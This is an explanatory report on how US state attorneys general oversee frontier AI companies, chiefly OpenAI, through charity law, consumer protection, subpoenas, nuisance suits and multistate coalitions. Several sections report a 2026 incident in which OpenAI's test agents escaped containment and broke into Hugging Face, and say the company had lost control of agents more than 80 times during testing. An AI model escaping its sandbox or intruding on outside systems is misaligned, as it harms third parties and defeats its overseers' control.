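# How State Attorneys General Oversee Frontier AI Companies

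## What a state attorney general can do to an AI company

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state. The attorney general defends the state in court, advises its agencies and sues on the public's behalf, and usually supervises charities and polices deceptive business practices. Since 2024 these officials have applied their powers to frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They have bargained over OpenAI's corporate structure, sent warning letters, demanded internal documents and, from June 2026, gone to court. Most of the law they have relied on is older than the technology. Legislatures and judges made it to regulate charities, protect consumers and stop public nuisances.

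### The office and its independence

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Governors appoint the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, while the legislature chooses in Maine and the state supreme court in Tennessee. An elected attorney general answers to the voters and can follow his or her own agenda, as the government-relations firm MultiState points out. Governors who appoint the attorney general seldom keep control afterwards. A law-school text on Open Casebook lists only Alaska and Wyoming as states where the attorney general serves at the governor's pleasure, as the US attorney general serves at the president's. A company with the governor's support may therefore still face opposition from the attorney general.

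A state attorney general's power depends largely on the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. *Common Law Powers* (Myers, 2018) explains that American attorneys general inherited the powers of their English predecessor and, in most states, keep whatever the legislature has not expressly taken away. In a leading 1976 case, a federal appeals court let Florida's attorney general sue major oil companies on behalf of state agencies that had not consented, because he had wide discretion to decide what the public interest required. Minnesota's supreme court has held that no other state officer can control the attorney general's decision to sue. But in a 2010 dispute over a gambling task force, Alabama's supreme court held that the governor's authority overrides the attorney general's.

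Myers lists nine states that give the attorney general no common-law powers, so their attorneys general need a statute behind every claim. Two of them, Arizona and Iowa, sued OpenAI in October 2026. California's and Delaware's attorneys general have common-law powers, within whatever limits their legislatures set. Legislatures can also limit an office's means of litigating. According to MultiState, Indiana's legislature passed a law in 2023 against contingency fees for outside counsel hired by the attorney general.

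A state may sue to protect its residents under a doctrine called *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country". In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court set out when federal courts will accept such a suit. Puerto Rico had sued Virginia apple growers who advertised for workers and then turned away most of the Puerto Ricans who applied. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because the loss of 787 temporary jobs could have only a slight effect on the island's economy, but the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed. The justices held that a state must have an interest of its own, apart from the claims of particular people, and that the health and economic well-being of its residents can be such an interest.

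An attorney general therefore needs no injured client. In an interview reported in KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), Dan Rayfield of Oregon said that no specific incident in his state had led him to sue OpenAI, and he pointed to incidents across the country. But attorneys general do not represent individuals, so a family with a claim against a chatbot's maker has to bring its own case. The *Snapp* test matters less for AI than its fame suggests, since nearly all the state suits against OpenAI are in state courts, where a state's own statutes usually determine who may sue.

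### Five tools

Attorneys general got their earliest results by supervising charities. A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors sell its assets too cheaply or drift from its purpose, so the attorney general objects on behalf of the people the charity is meant to serve. For OpenAI, that group is "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An attorney general can ask a court to stop a charity's transaction, so a company that needs the deal to close has good reason to negotiate first. This power covers only companies with a charity somewhere in their structure, which excludes most AI developers.

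Consumer-protection law applies to any company that sells to the public. The statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and in a typical case the attorney general compares what a company told its customers with what the product did. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as reliable and safe while releasing it without adequate guardrails, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Oregon Attorney General Rayfield alleges that OpenAI sold a product with serious safety problems that it did not disclose, according to his office's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026). Some statutes set penalties per violation, so they can add up quickly. Virginia's attorney general, who is suing Elon Musk's companies over sexualized images from their chatbot Grok, is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation,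 according to Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'*. Consumer-protection claims work best where a company has sold something or made a promise, and fit less easily when the danger arises inside a laboratory, before there is any product or customer.

An investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand, compels a company to hand over documents or testimony before anyone has filed a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He was investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the California Department of Justice's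 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his lawyers allege that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. They also report that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a company's answers fall short, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena or sue on what the office already knows.

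A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and a court can order whoever causes it to stop or to repair the damage. Attorneys general have had the power to prevent nuisances for as long as they have supervised charities. The 1868 New York decision *People v. Miner* puts both powers in a single entry of what Myers calls the most frequently cited list of the office's inherited powers. Bonta's suit applies the doctrine to OpenAI's model testing. He argues that badly contained experiments endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, including people who have never used ChatGPT. Of the five tools, nuisance law could give an attorney general the most control over a developer's internal research. It is probably also the least certain, because a judge would first have to accept that the risk from a software experiment is the kind of harm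 the doctrine covers.

Multistate action is any letter, investigation or set of lawsuits that several attorneys general coordinate. Letters take less commitment than joint litigation and are not legally binding. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general called on Musk's company to block Grok from creating sexualized images of children and of adults without their consent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Ten months later, two of the states were in court. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints shared counsel and large identical passages, although each state filed separately. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*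 (2026), which contrasts the group with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

Coalitions also step into cases that they did not start. Character.AI, a bankrupt chatbot company, planned to auction its platform together with the private chats from more than 21 million US accounts. A group of 42 attorneys general opposed the terms in November 2026, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. They asked the bankruptcy court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations from the sale. The day before the auction was due, KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* (2026) reported that it was still scheduled.

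### How a case usually ends

Most cases of this kind end in a settlement. Often the two sides write the terms and a judge enters them as a court order, called a consent judgment. If the company later breaks a consent judgment, the attorney general can ask the same court to enforce it, whereas a breach of a private agreement may require a new lawsuit. If the sides do not settle and the state wins, the judge can issue an injunction (an order to do something or to stop), impose civil penalties, and make the company repay customers or surrender its profits.

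The first state suit against OpenAI was filed only in June 2026, so cases against other companies are a better guide for now. In November 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general settled with Acima, a lease-to-own finance company, over deceptive advertising. The $183.5 million package included $43 million in restitution, $130 million off customers' lease balances and $1.5 million for the states, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Oregon's $125 million settlement with Meta is closer to what the states want from AI companies, because it changes the product. Meta must cap children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, lock them out at night and hold back push notifications during school hours, according to the Oregon Attorney General. OpenAI could afford a payment of that size, but an order about how it builds or tests its models would be a heavier burden. California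 Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking such an order. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

### Why OpenAI answers to Delaware and California

Any state with ChatGPT users can bring a consumer protection case against OpenAI. Delaware and California have additional authority over the company because its founders set it up as a nonprofit. They incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state, even if their offices are elsewhere. California's attorney general also has authority because OpenAI has its offices in San Francisco and holds charitable assets in the state.

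From 2019, OpenAI ran its commercial work through a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn, and the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. That control belonged to the charity, so any plan to loosen it had to satisfy both attorneys general. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit activities.

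Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, and she and Bonta pressed OpenAI to reconsider. This led to the recapitalization of October 2025, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.) In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an 18-month investigation and concessions on charitable assets and safety. He also got OpenAI to commit to staying in California, which helps keep it within his office's reach. When he sued a year later, he named both the Foundation and the company as defendants.

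### Three kinds of safety commitment

An attorney general can get three kinds of concessions from a company. The first is *governance terms*, which determine who makes decisions. Under Delaware's conditions of October 2025, for example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit's board and can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

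*Product safeguards* concern how a product already on the market behaves. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls and links a parent's account to a child's. Oregon's lawyers contend that young users can easily get around its protections and that it did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide or eating disorders.

*Development limits* restrict what a company may train or test, and how. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would put its agents in "more isolated" test environments (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI made that promise voluntarily and could presumably change it at will, which helps explain why Bonta wants a court order.

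Charity supervision suits governance terms because it concerns who controls a charity's property, and consumer law suits product safeguards. No tool is as well suited to development limits. California is trying to impose them using nuisance law and a statute on unfair business practices, neither of which mentions AI training.

### Main events, October 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
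| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general begins her review of OpenAI's restructuring | Delaware Department of Justice |
| 2025 | Bonta writes to 12 AI companies about sexually inappropriate exchanges between chatbots and children | California Department of Justice |
| 27 October 2025 | California and OpenAI conclude a memorandum of understanding; Bonta announces his concessions the next day | California Department of Justice |
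| 28 October 2025 | Delaware issues its Statement of No Objection to the recapitalization | Delaware Department of Justice |
| January 2026 | 35 attorneys general call on Musk's company to stop Grok from producing sexualized images | Jefferson Public Radio |
| January 2026 | California announces an investigation of Grok | California Department of Justice |
| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI | Newsroom America |
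| June 2026 or later | Texas sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Fox 7 Austin |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its AI broke into Hugging Face | Associated Press |
| About 30 September 2026 | California serves an investigative subpoena on OpenAI | California Department of Justice |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sue OpenAI | Bernard and Hendrix |
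| 16 November 2026 | California sues the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over unsafe development and testing | Associated Press |
| 17 November 2026 | Oregon sues OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion | KLCC |
| 23 November 2026 | Oregon and Virginia sue Musk's companies over Grok | Jefferson Public Radio |
| 24 November 2026 | California announces that 42 attorneys general oppose Character.AI's sale of user chats | Legal Reader |
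| 1 December 2026 | Scheduled date of the Character.AI auction | KALW |

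## Using charity law to gain a say over an AI company

State attorneys general first gained a say over a frontier AI company through charity law, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. An attorney general who supervises a charity can influence who controls the companies it owns, and on what terms.

### Why the attorney general acts for the public

People give property to a charity for a purpose, and the charity's directors must use it for that purpose. The directors may spend, invest or sell what the charity owns, but they must put anything they receive in exchange toward the same purpose.

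A donor can impose this restriction by creating a charitable trust. California courts look for an intention to create a trust, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. A nonprofit can also restrict itself through its founding documents. In December 2024 a California deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI about clauses in its articles of incorporation that "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to its charitable purpose, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. Such clauses are especially useful to an attorney general, who can rely on them without proving what any particular donor intended.

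A private trust has named beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee for misusing the money. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or a large part of it, and courts have feared that charities would face endless litigation if any of those people could sue. The attorney general therefore sues on their behalf. Under Delaware's version of the rule, the attorney general, elected by a state of about a million people, represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity.

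California's version is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code and is summarized in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, making charities comply with their articles of incorporation and protecting their assets. Sections 12582.1 and 12588 extend that authority to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

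California's authority over OpenAI's nonprofit depends on that extension, which OpenAI could have contested. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal governance, a rule called the internal affairs doctrine. When a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, they argued that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI's lawyers declined to debate the point in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) while they were cooperating with both states. Five months later OpenAI signed the memorandum, which lists its nonprofit as an example of an out-of-state charity covered by the California act.

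It was harder to determine what the nonprofit owned. In 2019 it transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to a new for-profit subsidiary, as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounted in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit had received fair value in return, based on an independent valuation. It got a capped equity stake and a right to any profits left after investors reached their caps. On this account, the charity's assets were mainly these two interests, and nobody had diverted them.

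The charity's right to leftover profits was unlikely to pay out, since the cap was above $250 billion. Control of the subsidiary mattered much more to the charity's mission, because it let the charity's board put safety ahead of profit. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, estimated in October 2024 that a buyer should pay at least $30 billion for that control, The Markup reported.

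### From first questions to a lawsuit

A proposed sale, merger or reorganization usually prompts a review, because it can permanently move assets out of a charity and the state has reason to act before it closes. OpenAI formally notified California of its recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025, and Bonta's office concluded the memorandum two weeks later. Most of the work came before the formal notice. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review a year earlier because of news reports about OpenAI's plans, and Lamerdin sent California's questions in December 2024.

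He asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, what they were worth and how the restructuring would work. The company had about a month to answer. An attorney general's office can also pay for its own analysis. The Delaware Department of Justice said Jennings hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the attorney general can offer to drop an objection in exchange for changes, or go to court.

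Neither state appears to have had the power to approve OpenAI's deal. Bonta promised that he "shall not object", and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection. MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition* says the two "approved" the recapitalization, which overstates their formal role. California law requires the attorney general's consent before a nonprofit sells a hospital or other health facility. Under the Corporations Code, most other California charities disposing of substantially all their assets need only give the attorney general 20 days' notice.

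The threat of a lawsuit can give an attorney general bargaining power over a company in the middle of a fundraising round, because a lawsuit takes time that the company may not have. OpenAI's lawyers told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that its recent investors had made their money conditional on near-term changes to its structure, so even a lawsuit that the state might lose could have endangered that funding. The same reasoning implies that an attorney general's bargaining power falls sharply once a deal closes. After that, the office has whatever rights it wrote into the agreement and its general power to sue over a breach of the charity's duties.

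Supervision has other limits. An attorney general cannot run the charity, and its directors keep considerable discretion over how to pursue its mission. The Internal Revenue Service handles federal tax exemption, a point OpenAI made to Bonta by citing his own office. Charity law also has no technical standard for AI. A judge can tell whether directors sold an asset for half its value, but a duty to benefit humanity offers little guidance on how securely a company must isolate a model during testing.

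### Blue Cross and Hershey

Critics of OpenAI's original plan often cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. According to The Markup, it eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The state's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, led the negotiations, so the case is better evidence of what charity law can achieve than of what an attorney general can achieve alone.

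Weissman wanted OpenAI to follow the same model, under which any for-profit company that took control would pay a fully independent nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the health care cases of the 1990s relied on statutes about health facilities and that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting to a business. The second argument became much stronger in May 2025, when OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control, because a charity that keeps control of a business has less claim to be paid for losing it. OpenAI still evidently saw value in the Blue Cross example. That spring it recruited Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, to a commission advising its nonprofit.

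In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to stop a charity from selling a company it controlled. The charity, the Milton Hershey School Trust, supports a Pennsylvania boarding school for children from poor families and held about 77 percent of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods. When its trustees explored a sale of the company, Fisher asked a county court to block it because it could harm the local community. The judge issued a preliminary injunction, and the state's Commonwealth Court upheld it in *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*. The trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley and gave up on selling.

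Fisher got the injunction without having to show that the price was too low, which suggests that an attorney general can oppose a charity's deal because of its wider effects. Someone worried about AI safety would want to do roughly the same. But the injunction was preliminary, and Fisher was running for governor that year in a state where the sale was unpopular. A court elsewhere might give more weight to the trustees' judgment, particularly if the charity badly needed the money.

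### Whether a donor can sue instead

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that trustees and others with a special interest in a charity could also sue, partly because the attorney general could hardly police every charity alone.

Donors gained a similar right in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). A donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery on condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the gift's terms. UCLA accepted the gift but did not hire anyone qualified. The court rejected its argument that only the attorney general could sue. Members of the public still have no such right. A ChatGPT user who believes OpenAI has betrayed its mission can write to the attorney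 general, as the 2025 petitioners did, but cannot sue to enforce the charity's duties.

Elon Musk tried to use a donor's right against OpenAI, which he co-founded. He gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office space. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and its leaders in federal court, claiming that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI replied that he had made a general donation with no such conditions. This mattered because a gift for a specific purpose can create a separate trust, while a gift for a charity's general purposes does not.

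That December Musk asked for an injunction against the restructuring. Jennings filed a friend-of-the-court brief that disclosed her own investigation (Law360, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*, 2025). Musk's side welcomed the investigation but complained that Delaware had come too late and could not protect his interests (Mealey's, *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*, 2025). In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction and called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). But she strongly indicated that she would be inclined to stop OpenAI's for-profit company from leaving the nonprofit's control if Musk proved that there was a trust (Fortune, 2025).

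Musk also wanted to sue in California's name as a relator, a private person who brings a case on the state's behalf with the attorney general's permission. Bonta's office refused in April 2025. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that his request did not serve the public interest and that he appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Two months earlier, Musk had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that when Musk's side asked the office to reconsider, Noble replied that no statute provided for that.

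Musk's own case continued, and OpenAI argued in its motion for summary judgment (2025) that he could not bring the charitable-trust claim because he had not made the cash donations himself. Most of them had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts that take legal ownership of a donor's money and then usually pass it on to the charity the donor recommends. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in January 2026. She held that Musk had standing as a donor and that using an intermediary did not remove it, especially since the funds had followed his advice. She left it to a trial to decide whether he had attached conditions to his gifts.

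By then California and Delaware had both agreed not to object to the recapitalization. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to usurp their authority. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The case still went to trial, so satisfying the attorneys general evidently does not guarantee that a company is safe from lawsuits by its donors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that in April 2026, shortly before the trial, OpenAI urged both attorneys general to investigate Musk for possible anticompetitive behavior.

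Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). After a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The cutoff dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

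Future donors can cite the January ruling on standing, although California's courts need not follow a federal trial judge's reading of state law. Donors will also have to sue promptly, which is difficult when a charity changes gradually and they learn only part of what is happening. But section 12596 of the Government Code gives California's attorney general ten years to bring such claims, so the deadline that defeated Musk would be less of an obstacle to Bonta or his successors.

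### Which AI companies charity law reaches

An attorney general can use this power over an AI company only if a charity owns or controls the business, and that charity is incorporated in the state or holds assets there. The office has real bargaining power only when the charity is planning a transaction that the state could delay or block.

OpenAI met all three conditions in 2025. Its nonprofit controlled the business, Delaware and California both had authority over that nonprofit, and OpenAI's investors were waiting for the recapitalization. The next big transaction may be a stock market listing. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for one by June 2026. A listing would be a natural occasion for another review but might not trigger one automatically. The October 2025 memorandum entitles California to advance notice of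 a short list of changes, including a change of control, and an ordinary public share sale may not be one of them.

Charity law is not always California's first choice, even against OpenAI. In the California Department of Justice's complaint over the Hugging Face attack, the caption cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, although the OpenAI Foundation is a defendant. The department's lawyers could have argued that reckless testing violates the foundation's charitable purpose, which includes developing AI safely. They would then have had to show that the nonprofit's directors breached their duties, whereas a nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public.

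Google and Meta do not meet the first condition because they are ordinary businesses. An attorney general could intervene to protect charitable grants if a company's foundation misspent its money, but that would give the state no say over the parent company's AI models. No charity controls Elon Musk's xAI either. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers described xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation based in Texas, without a charitable mission.

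Anthropic is the closest case, because it is a Delaware public benefit corporation with a stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its public purpose against profit, but it is still a business. It has not irrevocably dedicated its assets to charity, so it can sell them or pay out profits without owing the public their value. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of its directors. An attorney general could argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is charitable and so subject to supervision. That argument appears untested. Even if it succeeded, Anthropic's models would not become charitable property, because the trust's main power is to elect directors.

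Delaware law leaves enforcement of the directors' balancing duty mainly to shareholders. To sue, they must generally own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An investor with a stake that large may have little reason to demand more caution at the expense of profit. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter if the corporation abuses its powers, but a judge would be unlikely to dissolve a major AI company over a dispute about safety testing. In practice, attorneys general who want safety commitments from Anthropic have to use the same consumer-protection, nuisance and investigative powers they would use against Google or Meta.

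Mozilla has a nonprofit structure like OpenAI's, in which the Mozilla Foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. But founders choose their own corporate form, and OpenAI's experience gives the next AI company a reason to avoid becoming a charity. A public benefit corporation can advertise a similar mission without answering to an attorney general when it wants to restructure.

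## Negotiating OpenAI's restructuring, October 2024 to October 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, negotiated with OpenAI for about a year without suing it. They questioned the company, studied the value of what its nonprofit would exchange, heard from critics, and agreed not to oppose a revised plan in return for commitments from the company. Jennings's spokesman, Mat Marshall, said that Delaware seldom intervenes in this way and that the cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

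### The first plan

The dispute began before OpenAI had a plan to restructure. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all the employees supported him. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen concluded that the board had tried to control the business and failed. He wrote to Bonta in January 2024 and three more times by the end of September. Bonta's 18-month investigation probably began around April 2024.

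Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, two weeks after Reuters reported that OpenAI intended to end the nonprofit's control. California sent its written questions on 6 December. Six days later Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, urged Bonta to stop the conversion, The Markup reported. Meta argued that other startups would copy OpenAI and enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they were ready to make money.

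OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have become a very rich foundation with no say in how OpenAI built its models.

OpenAI later explained to Bonta why it needed a new structure. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, had taken more than 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 two years earlier. In 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion and Google $75 billion, mostly on AI. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary shares.

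These reasons supported simplifying what investors could buy, but did not obviously justify removing the nonprofit from control. Critics made that point in an open letter to both attorneys general, Not for Private Gain (2025). The only public justification they found for the change was that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider investors' interests. They replied that the board could already consider investors whenever doing so served the charity's purpose, so the plan would add only the freedom to favor investors at the charity's expense.

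### What the critics wanted

OpenAI's critics agreed that the attorneys general should stop the plan, but they disagreed about what should happen to the nonprofit. Some wanted it to keep control of the business. Others thought it had already failed and wanted its wealth to go to charities that OpenAI did not run.

A coalition of about 60 groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, took the second view. It filed a petition with Bonta on 9 April 2025, a formal step that required a response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the groups argued that Altman's return showed that the board could not protect the charity's assets. They also objected that OpenAI had dropped its founding commitment to open source technology, although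 donors had given money while it was in force.

The petitioners asked Bonta to investigate and then sue. They wanted a court to halt the restructuring, order a full accounting of the charity's assets and transfer those assets to independent charities. One signatory, the California Endowment, was created through the Blue Cross conversion.

*Not for Private Gain* called for the nonprofit to stay in charge. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he worried about who would own and control the technology once it existed (Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025)).

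The signatories mainly argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They said that funding hospitals and schools would not serve OpenAI's purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and that no amount of money could buy back the same influence over a leading AI developer. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

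They also listed safeguards that Altman had described to the US Senate in 2023, including nonprofit control, capped profits and a majority-independent board, and asked what had changed since. They said the attorneys general would lose their power to enforce the mission if a public benefit corporation took over.

Public Citizen wanted much more control over the technology itself. In its *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, Weissman proposed that OpenAI pay for an independent panel of experts to decide when the company had built AGI. OpenAI would report to the panel twice a year. Once the panel decided that it had succeeded, OpenAI would at least have to license the technology free of charge to California and the federal government. Weissman acknowledged that the idea was unorthodox. Charity law gave Bonta a plausible basis for protecting the nonprofit's property, but it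 is hard to see how he could have made the state a licensing authority for AGI.

### Why OpenAI changed its plan in May

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. But according to SiliconANGLE (2025), the revised plan kept the other steps of the original, including creating a public benefit corporation and removing the cap on investors' returns.

OpenAI sent Bonta its reply to the coalition's petition ten days later. Its lawyers wrote that the petitioners wanted him to block a restructuring that nobody was contemplating. That was true by then, but the petition had accurately described the plan at the time it was filed. The lawyers said the nonprofit would appoint the new company's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. They also rejected the claim that investors had defeated the nonprofit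 in 2023, and said the board had since added five independent directors and stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Altman also gave them some of the credit, telling employees that the decision followed discussions with both offices and with civic leaders, Fortune (2025) reported. Neither account is independent. Jennings's office had an interest in claiming a success, and OpenAI was thanking two officials who could still challenge its revised plan.

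OpenAI also faced pressure from others. In March, the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit had indicated that she might block the plan if he proved his case. The coalition filed its petition in April, and the former employees' letter became public less than two weeks before the announcement. The petitioners and former employees depended on the attorneys general because they could not block the deal themselves, but a judge could have ruled for Musk whatever the states decided.

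Investors were also more flexible than OpenAI's first plan had implied. They had reportedly objected to nonprofit control after Altman's firing, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. Yet within two days of the reversal, Altman said the Japanese investor SoftBank was still committed to investing up to $30 billion (The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025)). If SoftBank cared mainly about the profit cap, OpenAI could give the states what they wanted on control without losing SoftBank's investment.

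The attorneys general were therefore probably a necessary cause of the reversal, but not the only one. Their influence is easier to see in the terms that followed. In its May letter, OpenAI said the new company's directors would balance its mission against the interests of shareholders and other affected people. By October, the directors had to ignore shareholders' interests when deciding safety and security issues. The critics' *November Update* for Not for Private Gain credited the attorneys general with requiring the company's certificate of incorporation to put the mission first. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also said the company had made several changes because of its talks with the two offices.

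### What each side could threaten

The states' main threat was the delay a lawsuit would cause. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment round led by SoftBank. *Not for Private Gain* quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said that recent investors had also insisted on protection in case it failed to simplify its structure. Some could withhold promised money, while others could take their investment back with interest. A preliminary injunction that lasted into January 2026 might have triggered those terms.

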